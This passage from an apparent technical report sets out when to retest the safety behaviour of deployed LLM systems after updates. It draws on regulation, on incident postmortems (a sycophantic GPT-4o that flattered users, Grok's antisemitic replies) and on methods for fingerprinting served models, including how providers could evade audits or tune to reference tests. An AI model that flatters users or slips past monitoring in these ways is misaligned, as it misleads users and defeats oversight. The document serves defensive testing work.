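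The pharmacists can score only four groups a month, so even this may be too much for them. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) suggests a small, fixed set of important cases and past failures, which runs automatically after any change to the model, the prompt templates, the way the system ranks search results, or a large part of its documents. Three conversations from each of the pharmacy's twelve groups would make 36, which a pharmacist could score in little more than an hour. If the handover had stopped working altogether in one group, all three of its conversations would fail, but they would probably all pass if it had started to fail only one time in ten.

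## Rules for when a full retest is due

The supplier changes something in its assistant nearly every week. A full retest takes 14,400 tests, or four weeks' work at the normal pace, so the company can't run one after every change. But if small changes never call for a full retest, it will end up relying on results from a dozen slightly different systems. It needs to decide which changes void the old results before anybody is waiting to release one. Regulators and AI developers have drawn this line in different places:

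| Rules | What triggers new testing | How much | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, for high-risk systems | An unplanned change that affects compliance or the system's purpose | A new assessment, but no repeat of tests on unaffected aspects | The provider, under official supervision |
| EU code of practice, for the most capable general-purpose models | Anything that materially undermines the safety argument, or six months | A new risk assessment, including tests of the model | The developer, which reports to the EU's AI Office |
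| FDA change control plans, for medical devices | Each change listed in the plan | The tests in the plan | The FDA approves the plan, and the manufacturer runs the tests |
| NRC procedures, for nuclear plants | Maintenance on safety equipment | Every safety function that the work could have affected | The plant, with NRC inspectors checking a sample |

### When a change makes a new system

A high-risk AI system, such as one that ranks job applicants, will have to pass a conformity assessment against the AI Act's requirements before a company can sell it in the EU. According to the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 43*, the system needs a new assessment after any "substantial modification", even if only the current customer keeps using it. Schnurr explains in *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026) that this means a change that the provider did not foresee or plan in the original assessment,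 and that either affects compliance or alters the intended purpose. The AI Act Service Desk's *Recital 128* gives a new operating system or software architecture as an example.

Schnurr applies the definition to a retailer that buys a tool for screening job applicants. If the retailer also uses the tool to judge staff for promotion and adds a feature that analyses videos of candidates, that is probably a substantial modification. The change is harder to classify if the retailer retrains the tool on the last twelve months of applications or lowers the score needed to make the shortlist, or if the vendor replaces the underlying language model with a newer one. Whether the new model counts depends partly on what the original assessment anticipated.

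Schnurr wants the European Commission to publish criteria and lists of examples, as the EU's medical device regulators have done. The Commission was still preparing its guidelines in June 2026, and an EU document on IPEX, a website where the EU's parliaments exchange information, also lists them as under preparation. Schnurr's paper belongs to a series that received support or input from companies including Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft, which are not responsible for the paper's content.

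Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) reports that the duties for systems in the Act's list of high-risk uses, which includes recruitment, will apply from 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026. For AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules, the date is now 2 August 2028. The amending law, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), rewrites another paragraph of Article 43 but does not change the rule on substantial modification.

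That rule doesn't fit the supplier's assistant very well because, as Schnurr points out, a general-purpose system usually has no original conformity assessment to compare a change with. The EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models is more relevant. Its safety chapter is for developers of the most capable models. Under the version published in July 2025, a developer that signs must update its report on a model if it has reason to think that something has materially undermined its argument that the risks are acceptable. Further training, new tools or a serious incident could do this. If the developer made the change deliberately, it must finish the new assessment before releasing the change.

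The code also requires developers to send the AI Office a new report on their most capable models at least every six months. There are exceptions, for instance if the model hasn't changed or a more capable one is due within a month. Between full assessments, developers run lighter tests at points they choose, which they can define by time, training compute or the number of people with access.

The word "materially" is the weak point, because the supplier has to judge whether a change is material before running the tests that would show this, and a manager who wants to release the change has a reason to call it minor. *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), from the Commission's digital policy department, DG CNECT, examines who should be responsible for such judgements. The code requires each developer to allocate responsibility for risk oversight, risk ownership,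 risk support and monitoring, and risk assurance. The supplier should at least keep ownership and assurance separate, so that the person who classifies a change isn't the person who wants to release it.

Outsiders still depend heavily on what the developers tell them. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) describes an open letter in which campaigners and researchers urged the EU to build the capacity to check developers' claims, because the most demanding duties rely on self-declarations. The Commission has also asked OpenAI and Anthropic how they changed their risk assessments after recent safety incidents.

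### Changes approved in advance

American medical regulation offers a way to avoid arguing about every change. A manufacturer that applies to sell a medical device containing AI can include a predetermined change control plan, which the FDA reviews along with the device. The FDA's guidance, issued in December 2024, asks for three parts:

- a description of each change that the manufacturer intends to make;
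- a protocol for collecting data, retraining, testing and releasing the update, including the results it must achieve;
- an assessment of the risks, including the combined effect of all the planned changes.

Once the FDA has authorised the device with its plan, the manufacturer can make the listed changes without a new application, as long as it follows the protocol and the device passes the tests. Under the ordinary rules, a change outside the plan needs a new application if it could significantly affect safety or effectiveness.

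The supplier could write a similar plan for its refusal training. The plan might allow up to 500 new refusals a month, require a test of all 48 groups on the new weights, and block the release if any group has got significantly worse. This wouldn't save any tests, but the supplier would commit to a pass mark before it sees the results, when nobody knows which release the rule will delay.

The AI Act has a similar exception for systems that keep learning after release. Changes that the provider determined in advance and documented in the original assessment don't count as substantial modifications. Schnurr notes that providers can therefore choose strategically how broadly to define that assessment. Nobody can assess a model that doesn't exist yet, so a vendor that wants to list "newer versions of the underlying model" as a planned change can at most commit to testing each new version when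 it arrives.

Even a well-planned update can cause problems in another vendor's system. In another of Schnurr's examples, a hospital uses one AI system to estimate each patient's risk from surgery. A second system uses the estimate to suggest doses of anaesthetic, and a third uses it to decide how readily to raise an alarm after the operation. The first vendor recalibrates its system under a plan declared in advance, and its estimates become more accurate for elderly patients. The other two systems may now receive estimates outside the range that their vendors tested, and the alarms could get worse even though nobody has changed the alarm system.

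The pharmacy is in the same position as those vendors. An update could pass all 48 of the supplier's groups and still break the pharmacy's handover, which none of the 48 covers. The supplier's plan should therefore include telling customers before an update goes live.

### How much testing to repeat

In a new conformity assessment, manufacturers need not repeat tests on aspects that a modification leaves unaffected, according to the Commission's guide to EU product rules, which Schnurr cites. The supplier can rely on this guidance for ordinary code such as a permission check, but not for a change to the weights, which could affect every group.

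American nuclear plants follow the same principle for repairs. After maintenance, the NRC expects plants to test every safety function the work could have affected, including those the crew didn't intend to change. The test conditions must also be demanding enough. For example, the system that removes leftover heat from a reactor works under a wide range of pressures, so inspectors ask whether the plant tested the repaired part at the highest reasonable pressure. After retraining an AI system's refusals, the supplier should likewise test them in the harder settings of long conversations and tool use.

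NRC inspectors also look for work that could have disabled a function after it passed its test. The supplier could easily make this mistake during a full retest, which takes several days even with extra capacity. If an engineer edits the system prompt on the third day, the results from the first two days belong to a different configuration. The company should freeze the configuration until the retest ends, or retest any groups the edit could affect.

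The plant chooses and runs these tests itself. At most sites, inspectors examine about eight scheduled and post-maintenance tests a quarter, focusing on equipment that matters most to risk or has recently caused problems.

The NRC also limits the combined risk from many small changes. Plants with a suitable risk model may lengthen the intervals between their tests, as long as each change adds less than one in a million to the yearly chance of damage to the reactor core and all such changes together add less than one in 100,000. About ten changes close to the individual limit would therefore use up the combined limit. After lengthening an interval, a plant must also complete two or three satisfactory tests at the new interval before lengthening it again.

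### Compute, capability and time

AI developers have their own policies on when to test their most capable models for dangerous abilities. The early versions gave definite numbers, mostly in terms of effective compute, which is the computing power used in training, adjusted for improvements in method:

| Policy | Compute trigger | Time trigger |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, December 2023 | Every twofold increase during training | None |
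| Google DeepMind, May 2024 | Every sixfold increase | Every three months of progress in fine-tuning |
| Anthropic, October 2024 | A fourfold increase since the last full assessment | Six months of accumulated fine-tuning and similar improvements |

If effective compute grew sixteenfold, these rules would call for four rounds of testing at OpenAI, two at Anthropic and one at Google DeepMind. All three companies have since rewritten their policies. OpenAI's April 2025 version dropped the doubling rule and covers new frontier models, some new agents, and deployment changes big enough to make the earlier reports inapplicable. In each case the company decides for itself whether it has reached a trigger.

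The supplier can't use the compute triggers to decide when to retest the assistant's refusals. Those triggers make sense for dangerous abilities, which tend to grow with the scale of training. But training on a few hundred extra refusals uses a tiny fraction of the original compute, and a new system prompt uses none, though either can change what the assistant refuses. The time triggers are more useful because they catch the combined effect of many small improvements that wouldn't individually require a test.

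In September 2026, OpenAI proposed safety cases before frontier training runs continue. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The decision would then come before the model is finished. The safety case couldn't replace a retest at release, because the weights would keep changing after it was accepted.

### Three triggers based on behaviour

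Abraham and Bucknall (2026), in *Silent Updates*, object that terms such as "material change" and "substantial modification" rarely come with a threshold in how the system behaves. The Commission has given an indicative threshold for general-purpose models, but it uses training compute and mainly concerns fine-tuning. Abraham and Bucknall propose three triggers instead, each with its own consequence:

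| Trigger | What sets it off | What the provider must do |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | Benchmark scores shift beyond a threshold, refusals change significantly on a fixed set of safety tests, or a new dangerous ability appears | Re-evaluate the model in full |
| Drift | Replies to a large, fixed set of prompts shift beyond a calibrated threshold, for example in meaning or in how often they keep to a required format | Update the documentation |
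| Component | The provider changes the system prompt, a classifier, routing, tools, the search system, the reasoning budget or the way text is split into tokens | Disclose the change in a log within a fixed time |

The component trigger is the easiest to apply because a company knows when it has edited its own system prompt, whereas someone has to run tests to find out whether capability or drift has crossed a threshold. A log of these edits would help the pharmacy a great deal, since the pharmacy could run its own check whenever a new entry appeared.

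The proposal's list of components omits the weights, so fine-tuning that stays below the other two thresholds might trigger nothing. The supplier's internal rule should also require more than disclosure after a component change, because a log entry doesn't show whether the safeguards still work.

Abraham and Bucknall call their thresholds illustrative and don't try to settle how to calibrate them, but the choice matters a lot. Suppose the supplier uses 60 items from each of its 48 groups as the fixed set, 2,880 in all, and 0.1% of them normally fail. It could require a full retest if ten or more items fail. An unchanged system would reach that threshold only about once in 1,200 runs. If an update raised the failure rate to 0.7% in every group, the rule would catch it about 99% of the time. But if the update made one group fail on 10% of requests and left the others alone, the rule would miss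 it about 60% of the time. The supplier therefore also needs a threshold for each group.

A more basic objection is that providers may optimise for the reference tests while the assistant's behaviour drifts elsewhere. Abraham and Bucknall accept this and suggest rotating the tests or giving qualified outsiders private ones, but they expect these measures only to reduce the problem. The objection is a good reason to keep a retest trigger that doesn't depend on test scores. If new weights always lead to a full retest, providers can't use a good score on the reference set to avoid one, though the retest still needs fresh items.

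### A decision table for the supplier

The supplier can combine these ideas in one table that shows what to retest, based on what changed and which groups depend on it. Test results can only add to this testing.

| Change | What to test | Number of tests |
|---|---|---|
| New weights, from fine-tuning or merging, or a new base model | All 48 groups in full | 14,400 |
| Same model stored less precisely (quantization) | 60 items in each of the 48 groups | 2,880 |
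| System prompt used in every setting | 60 items in each of the 48 groups | 2,880 |
| System prompt of the chat window only | 60 items in each of the 36 groups outside the API | 2,160 |
| New tool for the model | The 24 groups for tool use and long conversations, in full | 7,200 |
| Output classifier | Saved replies from all 48 groups, plus 600 known dangerous replies | 15,000, nearly all automatic |
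| Anything outside the safety path | One item in each group | 48 |
| Ten smaller changes since the last full retest, or six months | All 48 groups in full | 14,400 |

In the rows with 60 items per group, any failure in a group requires testing that group on all 300 items. The row for the chat window's prompt excludes the 12 API groups because developers' software sends its own prompts.

The retest in the classifier row takes less work than it appears to. A new classifier doesn't change what the model writes, so the company can run it on replies from earlier rounds, if the model and prompts haven't changed and it saved each reply before the old classifier acted on it. Specialists need to review only the replies on which the two classifiers disagree. In a longer conversation, the company has to rerun everything after a disagreement, because the user would have seen something different.

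Because most of the saved replies are refusals, the company adds 50 dangerous replies it has on file for each of the 12 kinds of request. If the new classifier catches all 50 for one kind, its miss rate for replies like those is probably below 6%. The company should finish by sending a few live requests to confirm that the new classifier is connected.

A change is outside the safety path if no message, reply or tool call passes through the part that changed, such as new colours on the billing page. For the pharmacy, a new layout for the pharmacist's screen would be inside the safety path, because the handover ends there. The short check of 48 items is a precaution against misclassifying the change. If the change made 10% of requests succeed in every group, there would be a 99% chance that at least one item failed. If it did so in only one group, the chance would be 10%.

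### When small changes add up

The limit of ten smaller changes comes from the invented figures that the supplier used to set its test interval. A change to the system prompt, classifier or routing had a 0.3% chance of breaking any given group, and a model update had a 3% chance. The chance that at least one of ten smaller changes has broken the group is 1 − 0.997^10, or about 3%, so ten smaller changes justify a full retest if one model update does. The limit is slightly cautious because the partial tests after each change will have caught some of the faults.

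A second reason for counting changes is that their effects can add up even when each is too small for the tests to detect. If each change adds 0.2 percentage points to a group's failure rate, ten changes raise it from 1% to 3%. The company should therefore compare the current system with the one it accepted at the last full retest, not just with last month's. Comparing their existing results is difficult because the rotation replaces all the original test items within 20 weeks. If the company has kept the accepted version, it can run the current items on both systems, which takes 28,800 tests. With 300 items in each group, it may still miss a tripling of the failure rate in one group, but a tripling across all 48 groups would raise the total from about 144 failures to 432.

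The six-month limit covers unlogged changes and unannounced attacks. It will rarely trigger a retest while the supplier updates its model every ten weeks, because each update already requires a full retest and resets both counters. Those updates add about 75,000 tests a year to the 187,000 in the normal rotation, an increase of 40%. The company could run fewer of these additional tests by releasing several changes to the weights together, but it would then be harder to tell which change had caused a failure.

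These rules work only if the company classifies each change honestly. If it isn't clear which row applies, the company should use the one with more tests. Someone outside the release team should classify the change and write down the reason. An internal auditor can check a few of the smaller changes each quarter, as NRC inspectors do with a plant's tests.

The pharmacy can use only part of the table, since it often won't know what has changed. When the supplier announces a new model, the pharmacy should retest all twelve of its groups. This would take three months of its pharmacists' normal testing time, so it should either pay for extra hours or stay on the old model until the retest is finished. For other announced changes, it can run its short check of 36 conversations. It should also run that check every month, whether or not it has heard of a change.

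The pharmacy can ask for better information in its contract. If its assistant counts as high-risk under the AI Act and the pharmacy is legally the provider, the amended Act will require a written agreement with the supplier that specifies the information, technical access and other help the pharmacy needs to meet its obligations. The pharmacy should use the agreement to secure advance notice of changes, with a version name and date for each, and continued access to the old version while it tests the new one.

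## Updates that the scheduled tests miss

The supplier's decision table works only if somebody notices each change and the tests measure whatever the change damages. In 2025 and 2026, updates made products at OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI worse because one of these conditions was not met. Some updates passed tests that did not cover the behaviour that got worse, and others changed a part of the live product that the tests did not reach.

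### Tested, but not for the fault

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI replaced the GPT-4o model in ChatGPT with an updated version. The new version was sycophantic. It flattered users, confirmed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them into impulsive decisions. About 500 million people used ChatGPT each week at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI had concluded from user feedback and internal signals that something was wrong. It edited the system prompt that night to limit the damage, and on Monday it began restoring the earlier version, which took about 24 hours.

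OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the checks that the update had passed. Automated tests covered maths, coding, personality and general usefulness. The safety tests that could block a release dealt mostly with direct harm by malicious users, and OpenAI also tested replies about suicide and health. Experts chatted with the model, and a few users tried it in an A/B test, a live comparison with the old version. The automated results were mostly good, and the users seemed to like the model. None of the release tests measured sycophancy, although OpenAI's published rules for its models discouraged it and staff had discussed the risk for some time. Some of the experts felt the model was slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway and later called that the wrong decision.

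The A/B test was a poor check on this fault. It counted users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and the update had added the same ratings to the model's training. OpenAI thinks these ratings favoured agreeable replies. A model trained to earn good ratings will tend to do well in a test that counts them, even if its advice is poor.

The ratings were one of several changes in the update, and each had looked beneficial by itself. OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the part of the training that had kept sycophancy in check. The supplier therefore can't approve a release based only on separate tests of each change. Tests of its 48 behaviour groups would probably have missed this fault too, since the groups all concern dangerous requests. Someone comparing a few dozen ordinary conversations from the old and new versions might have caught it.

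Afterwards OpenAI added sycophancy tests to its release process and promised to hold back updates that have behavioural problems, even when the numbers look good. It also promised to announce small updates. It hadn't announced this one because it expected the change to be subtle.

A comparable case followed a year later in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces users' complaints to three changes:

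| Change | Live in 2026 | What Anthropic's tests had shown |
|---|---|---|
| Default reasoning effort lowered from high to medium | 4 March to 7 April | Slightly worse results, which Anthropic accepted in return for speed |
| Code that clears old reasoning from idle sessions | 26 March to 10 April | No fault |
| Instruction to keep replies short | 16 to 20 April | No loss after several weeks of testing |

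The instruction limited final replies to 100 words unless the task needed more. While investigating the complaints, engineers removed lines of the system prompt one at a time and ran a wider set of tests, one of which showed a 3% drop. A drop that small is easy to miss. If the 3% means percentage points, and a tenth of the scores flip between versions, a paired comparison needs about 870 questions for an 80% chance of detecting it.

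The fault in the second change appeared only in sessions that had been idle for more than an hour. The software was supposed to clear the old reasoning once, but it kept clearing it on every later turn, so Claude lost its record of why it had done things. The code passed human and automated reviews, several kinds of software test and use by Anthropic's own staff. Two unrelated experiments also hid the fault from the people looking for it. The pharmacy's tests could have a similar gap, which the pharmacy can close by adding a test in which a customer mentions an overdose after leaving the chat idle for more than an hour.

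Anthropic now runs a broad set of tests on every change to Claude Code's system prompt. It has also promised to release risky changes gradually, and it wants more of its staff to use the public version.

Outsiders also found signs of the decline. According to InfoQ (2026), Stella Laurenzo analysed 6,852 session files with 234,760 tool calls and found that Claude had moved from researching a problem first to editing straight away. Anthropic has not confirmed all of her claims, but the symptoms largely match. The pharmacy could similarly monitor its own records by counting handovers. If it normally has 20 a month, it would have ten or fewer by chance in only about 1% of months. But a complete failure in one of its twelve groups would lower the average only from 20 to about 18, a drop that a monthly count can't reveal.

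### Faults outside the tested path

In August 2025, users began to complain about Claude's answers, though Anthropic had not announced any change to the models concerned. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) blames three faults in the equipment and software that run the models:

| Fault | Dates | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Routing | 5 August to 4 September, when Anthropic began to install a fix | Some requests to Claude Sonnet 4 went to servers set up for much longer conversations |
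| Server configuration | 25 August to 2 September | Stray Thai or Chinese characters in English replies, and obvious errors in code |
| Choice of the next word | From 25 or 26 August; reversed on 4 September for Haiku 3.5 and 12 September for Opus 3 | The software sometimes dropped the most likely word |

The routing fault at first affected 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests. On 29 August, engineers made a routine change to how they spread traffic between servers, and two days later the share reached 16% in the worst hour. About 30% of Claude Code users active during the fault had at least one message go to the wrong kind of server. The routing was also "sticky", so a conversation sent to the wrong server tended to stay there. Some users had trouble repeatedly while others had none, which made the complaints look contradictory.

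The third fault appeared after a repair. In December 2024, engineers had added a workaround because the software occasionally dropped the most likely word. In August they fixed what they thought was the cause and removed the workaround, which exposed a deeper fault in the compiler, the program that translates code for the chips. The same prompt could then succeed on one request and fail on the next.

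Anthropic's benchmarks, safety evaluations, spot checks and trial releases to small groups didn't reveal the decline, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. Staff couldn't easily tell the first complaints from normal grumbling, and privacy rules limited which conversations they could read. Anthropic began its investigation only in late August. Its public log, *Model output quality* (2025), marks the incident as resolved on 17 September. The company has since developed more sensitive tests and decided to run evaluations continuously on its production systems.

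Even tests on production systems can miss a fault that affects few requests. Suppose the supplier's assistant normally fails on 1% of dangerous requests and a misrouted request fails 10% of the time. With 0.8% of requests misrouted, the overall failure rate rises only to 1.07%. In a full set of 14,400 tests, the company would expect about 154 failures instead of 144, which is well within the noise. With 16% misrouted, it would expect about 350 and could hardly miss the change. (Anthropic reported worse answers, not weaker refusals, so the 10% is only an illustration.)

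xAI's chatbot Grok, which answers posts on the social network X, had two failures in 2025 that began with its instructions. At about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May, somebody changed its system prompt without authorisation. The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025) reports that Grok then brought up "white genocide" in South Africa when users asked about a picture of a dog or a baseball player. xAI admitted in a statement, which VentureBeat reproduced, that the change had circumvented its code review. The company restored the old prompt and began to publish its prompts on GitHub, a website for sharing code. It also promised stricter reviews and a monitoring team that would work day and night. xAI had already blamed a change to the prompt in February on one employee.

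These measures did not prevent a worse incident. At about 11 p.m. on 7 July, an update to another part of the code added outdated instructions to Grok's intended ones. These included not being afraid of offending people who are politically correct and reflecting the tone of the post it was answering. Grok posted antisemitic replies and praised Hitler. xAI noticed the next morning and switched the bot off after the update had been live for 16 hours. According to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025), the company identified the harmful lines through experiments, removed the old code and restructured the system. It also published the new prompt, but a published prompt helps only if it matches the text the software sends to the model.

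Scheduled tests are unlikely to catch faults this short. If the supplier tests for a few hours once a week, a 16-hour fault has about a one in ten chance of overlapping with a round, and each round covers only a quarter of the groups.

People noticed these faults because they could see flattery, stray characters and praise for Hitler on their screens. Hidden failures, such as an overdose handover that stops working, are less likely to become public, so these incidents are weak evidence of how often updates break refusals or handovers.

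### What providers tell outsiders

A customer who wants to know whether the tested model is still the one in use depends heavily on the provider's word. Abraham and Bucknall surveyed nine companies that offer their own models through an API, including OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek, and seven hosts that run models for customers, such as Amazon's Bedrock. They scored the nine companies on 29 questions, using public documents and ordinary API access:

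| What the company provides | Companies, out of nine |
|---|---|
| Model names with a version or date | 9 |
| Safety results in numbers | 7 |
| Documentation of a name that a customer can pin to one fixed version | 5 |
| A map from each alias to the version it currently stands for | 2 |
| A safety report that names the exact version tested | 1, in part |
| A way for outsiders to verify that the served system is the evaluated one | 0 |

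An alias is a model name that the provider can point at a newer version without telling anyone. DeepSeek's release notes show that the alias "deepseek-chat" stood for ten successive releases over 19 months, so software that used the name throughout would have run on all ten. Kaplan cites an experiment by Kirgis and colleagues, who tested ChatGPT-5 through an alias twice, two months apart. In long conversations, the balance between harmful and helpful behaviour had reversed by the second test.

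Safety reports often use similarly loose names. OpenAI's report on GPT-5 gives results for "gpt-5-thinking" and "gpt-5-main", while the API offers dated versions, and no public information connects the two. Anthropic came closest to solving this problem. Its report on Claude Opus 4.7 states that the tests used the final released version, but some of the figures for dangerous abilities are the highest from several internal versions, including ones without safeguards. Even when a safety report names the right version, the customer has to trust that the API serves it with the same system prompt and classifiers.

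Updates are harder to track in chatbots than in APIs. Of the seven companies that offer both, none discloses which dated version its chatbot uses. Eight of the nine companies publish release notes, but only two flag changes that affect safety.

The same model can also behave differently at different hosts. Microsoft's Azure service applies a content filter by default that OpenAI's own API lacks. Of the seven hosts, only Together AI states the numerical precision at which it runs each model. Replicate labels each deployment with a content hash, a short code computed from the files, so an evaluator can check whether a deployment is identical to one tested earlier. Other hosts lack such labels, though Replicate's use of them shows that they are technically possible.

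The survey measures public disclosure, so a zero means that Abraham and Bucknall found no public evidence, and the company may still have good controls internally. One person did all the scoring, and a co-author checked whether the evidence supported each score but did not score the companies independently. The lack of independent scoring matters more for close calls, such as what counts as documenting a change in behaviour, than for the finding that there is no way to verify a served model, because they searched specifically for counterexamples to that finding.

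Independent testing could fill some of the gap, but six of the nine companies have terms that restrict or could discourage benchmarking, so the pharmacy should make sure its contract allows it to test the assistant and keep the results.

### Pinning and recording the configuration

To detect an unannounced change, the supplier needs an exact record of what it accepted. The weights are only one part of this:

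| Part | What to pin or record | Case in which it changed |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | A hash of the files | GPT-4o, April 2025 |
| System prompt | A hash of the complete text that reaches the model | Grok, May and July 2025; Claude Code, April 2026 |
| Reasoning setting | The default in each product | Claude Code, March 2026 |
| Conversation history | The version of the code that stores and trims it | Claude Code, March 2026 |
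| Output classifier | Its version and blocking threshold | None of these |
| Routing | The group of servers that answered each test item | Claude, August 2025 |
| Serving software and hardware | Compiler version, type of chip and numerical precision | Claude, August 2025 |

The software has to hash the system prompt at the last step before the text enters the model. A check on the approved file would have missed an error like Grok's in July, when other code brought in the old instructions. The software also has to leave parts that legitimately vary, such as the date, out of the hash. It can then compare the hash with the approved one on every request and raise an alarm within seconds, much sooner than any test of behaviour.

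The pharmacy can record far less. It should request a fixed model version instead of an alias, and log any version name the API returns with each reply. This protects it against an ordinary move to a newer model. It wouldn't have protected against Anthropic's faults of August 2025, because those were in the servers and the name "Sonnet 4" was still correct.

### Testing through the path that users take

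The supplier can send its test items from ordinary accounts through the same website, apps and API addresses that customers use. If it tests on a separate copy of the system, it learns nothing about the routing that customers' requests pass through before they reach the live system.

It should also spread the items across server locations, types of chip and customer platforms. Anthropic's output corruption affected its own API but not the versions of Claude on Amazon's and Google's platforms, so a tester who used only Amazon's would have missed it. Sticky routing is another reason to start many separate conversations. If 0.8% of sessions were going to the wrong servers and the supplier sent all 300 items of a group through one long session, there would be a 99.2% chance that no item reached those servers. With 300 separate sessions, there is a 91% chance that at least one does. One item rarely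 proves anything, but if the record shows which servers answered, the company can investigate the misrouting directly.

Some faults depend on the state of a conversation or account. The supplier can set aside a few test items in each group for sessions that have been idle, users with stored memories and old versions of the app. The number of combinations grows quickly, so the supplier should rotate them along with the other items.

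### Checking identity before each round

The supplier should check that the system is the one in its record before running 3,600 test items. It can compare hashes for most components. The pharmacy can see only the replies, so it needs a behavioural fingerprint, which is a set of measurements of how the model answers fixed prompts.

A fingerprint also needs a null test on an unchanged model. Kaplan cites a comparison of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 by Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2024), in which the same version gave different answers to 2.8% and 7.0% of repeated questions.

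Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, allow for this variation and need only the text of the replies. The tester collects several replies to each prompt from the old and the new system and compares them in pairs, counting the positions at which two replies have the same word or character. The statistic is

average matches among old replies + average matches among new replies − 2 × average matches between old and new

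Suppose two old replies match at 12 positions on average, and so do two new ones, but an old and a new reply match at only nine. The result is 12 + 12 − 2 × 9 = 6. If nothing had changed, it would be close to zero. To check whether 6 could be chance, the tester repeatedly reassigns the replies to the old and new groups at random and recalculates. If fewer than 5% of the shuffled results are 6 or more, the difference is significant at the usual level.

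In simulations, Gao and colleagues used 25 prompts that asked a model to continue a passage from Wikipedia, with ten replies of up to 50 tokens each. Across several kinds of change, such as lower numerical precision and hidden watermarks in the text, the test typically detected a real change about three times in four (median power 77.4%). It was much less likely to detect a mild reduction in precision, from 32 to 16 bits. After just 42 steps of fine-tuning on programming tasks, the test still detected the change more than half the time with the Wikipedia prompts. This fits the argument for retesting every group when the weights change.

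They then tested 31 commercial versions of Meta's Llama models in the summer of 2024, and 11 differed from the weights that Meta had released. One host's version of a small Llama model differed from the original about as much as GPT-3.5 Turbo did. The most expensive single audit cost 93 cents. The hosts may have changed a lot since these tests.

Another approach uses the probabilities that a model assigns to possible next words, which some APIs return as logarithms. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) repeatedly request a single token of output and compare the average log probabilities over time. Their test detects changes as small as one step of fine-tuning, and they report that it costs a thousandth as much as existing methods. It works only with APIs that return log probabilities.

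Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, get round this restriction with "border inputs", prompts for which two or more next words are tied as the most likely. A simple calculation shows why a tie helps. If the model scores one word higher than another by d, and those are the only real candidates, it picks the first with probability

1/(1 + e^(−d/T))

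Here T is the temperature, the setting that controls how random the choice is. At a low temperature of 0.1, two tied words each have a 50% chance. If an update raises the first word's lead by 0.1, its chance rises to 73%, a change large enough to detect with a few dozen repeats. For an ordinary prompt on which the first word leads by 1, the same update raises its chance from 99.995% to 99.998%, which is too small a change to notice.

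The researchers found border inputs easily for most of the systems they tested. Their method, B3IT, needs only the text of the replies, performs about as well as the best methods that use log probabilities, and costs a thirtieth as much as existing methods. The pharmacy could use it if the supplier lets customers set the temperature.

Because the supplier owns the weights, it can also keep a trusted copy of the model on a separate machine and compare the live service with it. *DiFR* (2025) describes such a test by Zhu and colleagues. For each prompt, the tester takes one reply from the live service and typically 100 from the trusted copy, then ranks the live reply among them by the probability the copy assigns to each. If both are the same model, every rank is equally likely, so ranks that cluster suggest a difference. The test can detect a fault that has been present since the service's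 first day, which a comparison with the service's own earlier replies would miss.

### Partial swaps and evasion

Fingerprints work best when every request goes to the changed system. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai et al., 2025) examines providers who secretly substitute a cheaper model, and considers how they could defeat an audit. A provider could send only a random subset of requests to the cheaper model, or recognise the auditor's prompts and send those to the genuine model.

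A provider is harder to catch if it swaps the model for only some requests. The statistic used by Gao and colleagues estimates a squared distance, so if one request in ten goes to another model, that distance is a hundredth of what it would be under a full swap, and the tester needs roughly 100 times as many replies. For a fault that affects 0.8% of requests at random, the tester needs about 16,000 times as many. A fingerprint would therefore have been almost useless against Anthropic's routing fault in its first weeks. *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (2026) describes a method, tested on 16 models, that tries to estimate what share of a reseller's requests goes to a substitute.

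The pharmacy should hide and renew its fingerprint prompts like any other test items, even though it has no reason to think its supplier is cheating.

### A changed fingerprint and a broken safeguard

A change in the fingerprint shows that the replies have changed, but not whether the change matters for safety. When Gao and colleagues compared versions of Llama on programming problems, the distance between two versions explained only about 39% of the variation in the gap between their accuracy scores. Some pairs were far apart because they failed in different ways, one with faulty code and the other with gibberish. A move to new chips could likewise change a fingerprint without affecting any refusals.

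The opposite error, missing a real change, is more dangerous. If somebody switches off the supplier's output classifier, the model will continue a Wikipedia passage exactly as before, because the classifier never acted on such replies. A change to the system prompt that affects only questions about medicines might also leave the replies to border inputs on other subjects unchanged. The identity check therefore needs some items that trigger each safeguard, such as a dangerous reply from the company's file for the classifier and a plain overdose message for the pharmacy's handover. A few such items can reliably detect the complete failure of a safeguard, but not a partial one.

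A check before each weekly round would also raise two or three false alarms a year at the 5% level. At the 1% level, it would raise about one every two years but miss more real changes. Repeating the check with new replies after an alarm removes some of the false alarms, but not all, because the stored sample of old replies may be unusual.

After a confirmed alarm, the supplier should put the round on hold, since its results might come from two different systems. It should then look for a matching entry in its change log. If there is one, the decision table shows what to retest. If there isn't, the supplier should compare the live components with its record one by one, and run 60 items in each of the 48 groups in the meantime. If it still can't find the cause, it can't rule out that the weights have changed, and should do a full retest. The pharmacy can ask the supplier what happened and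 run its 36 conversations the same day. If the supplier has no explanation, the pharmacy should treat the assistant as a new model and retest all twelve groups, even if all 36 conversations went well.

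## Failures shared between components

The supplier relies on two safeguards, the model's refusals and the output classifier. Suppose each alone would miss 1% of dangerous requests. If their misses were independent, only 0.01% of dangerous requests would get past both. But some requests, such as those disguised as fiction, may be hard for both to catch. If the classifier misses every dangerous request that the model fails to refuse, 1% still succeed, the same as with no classifier.

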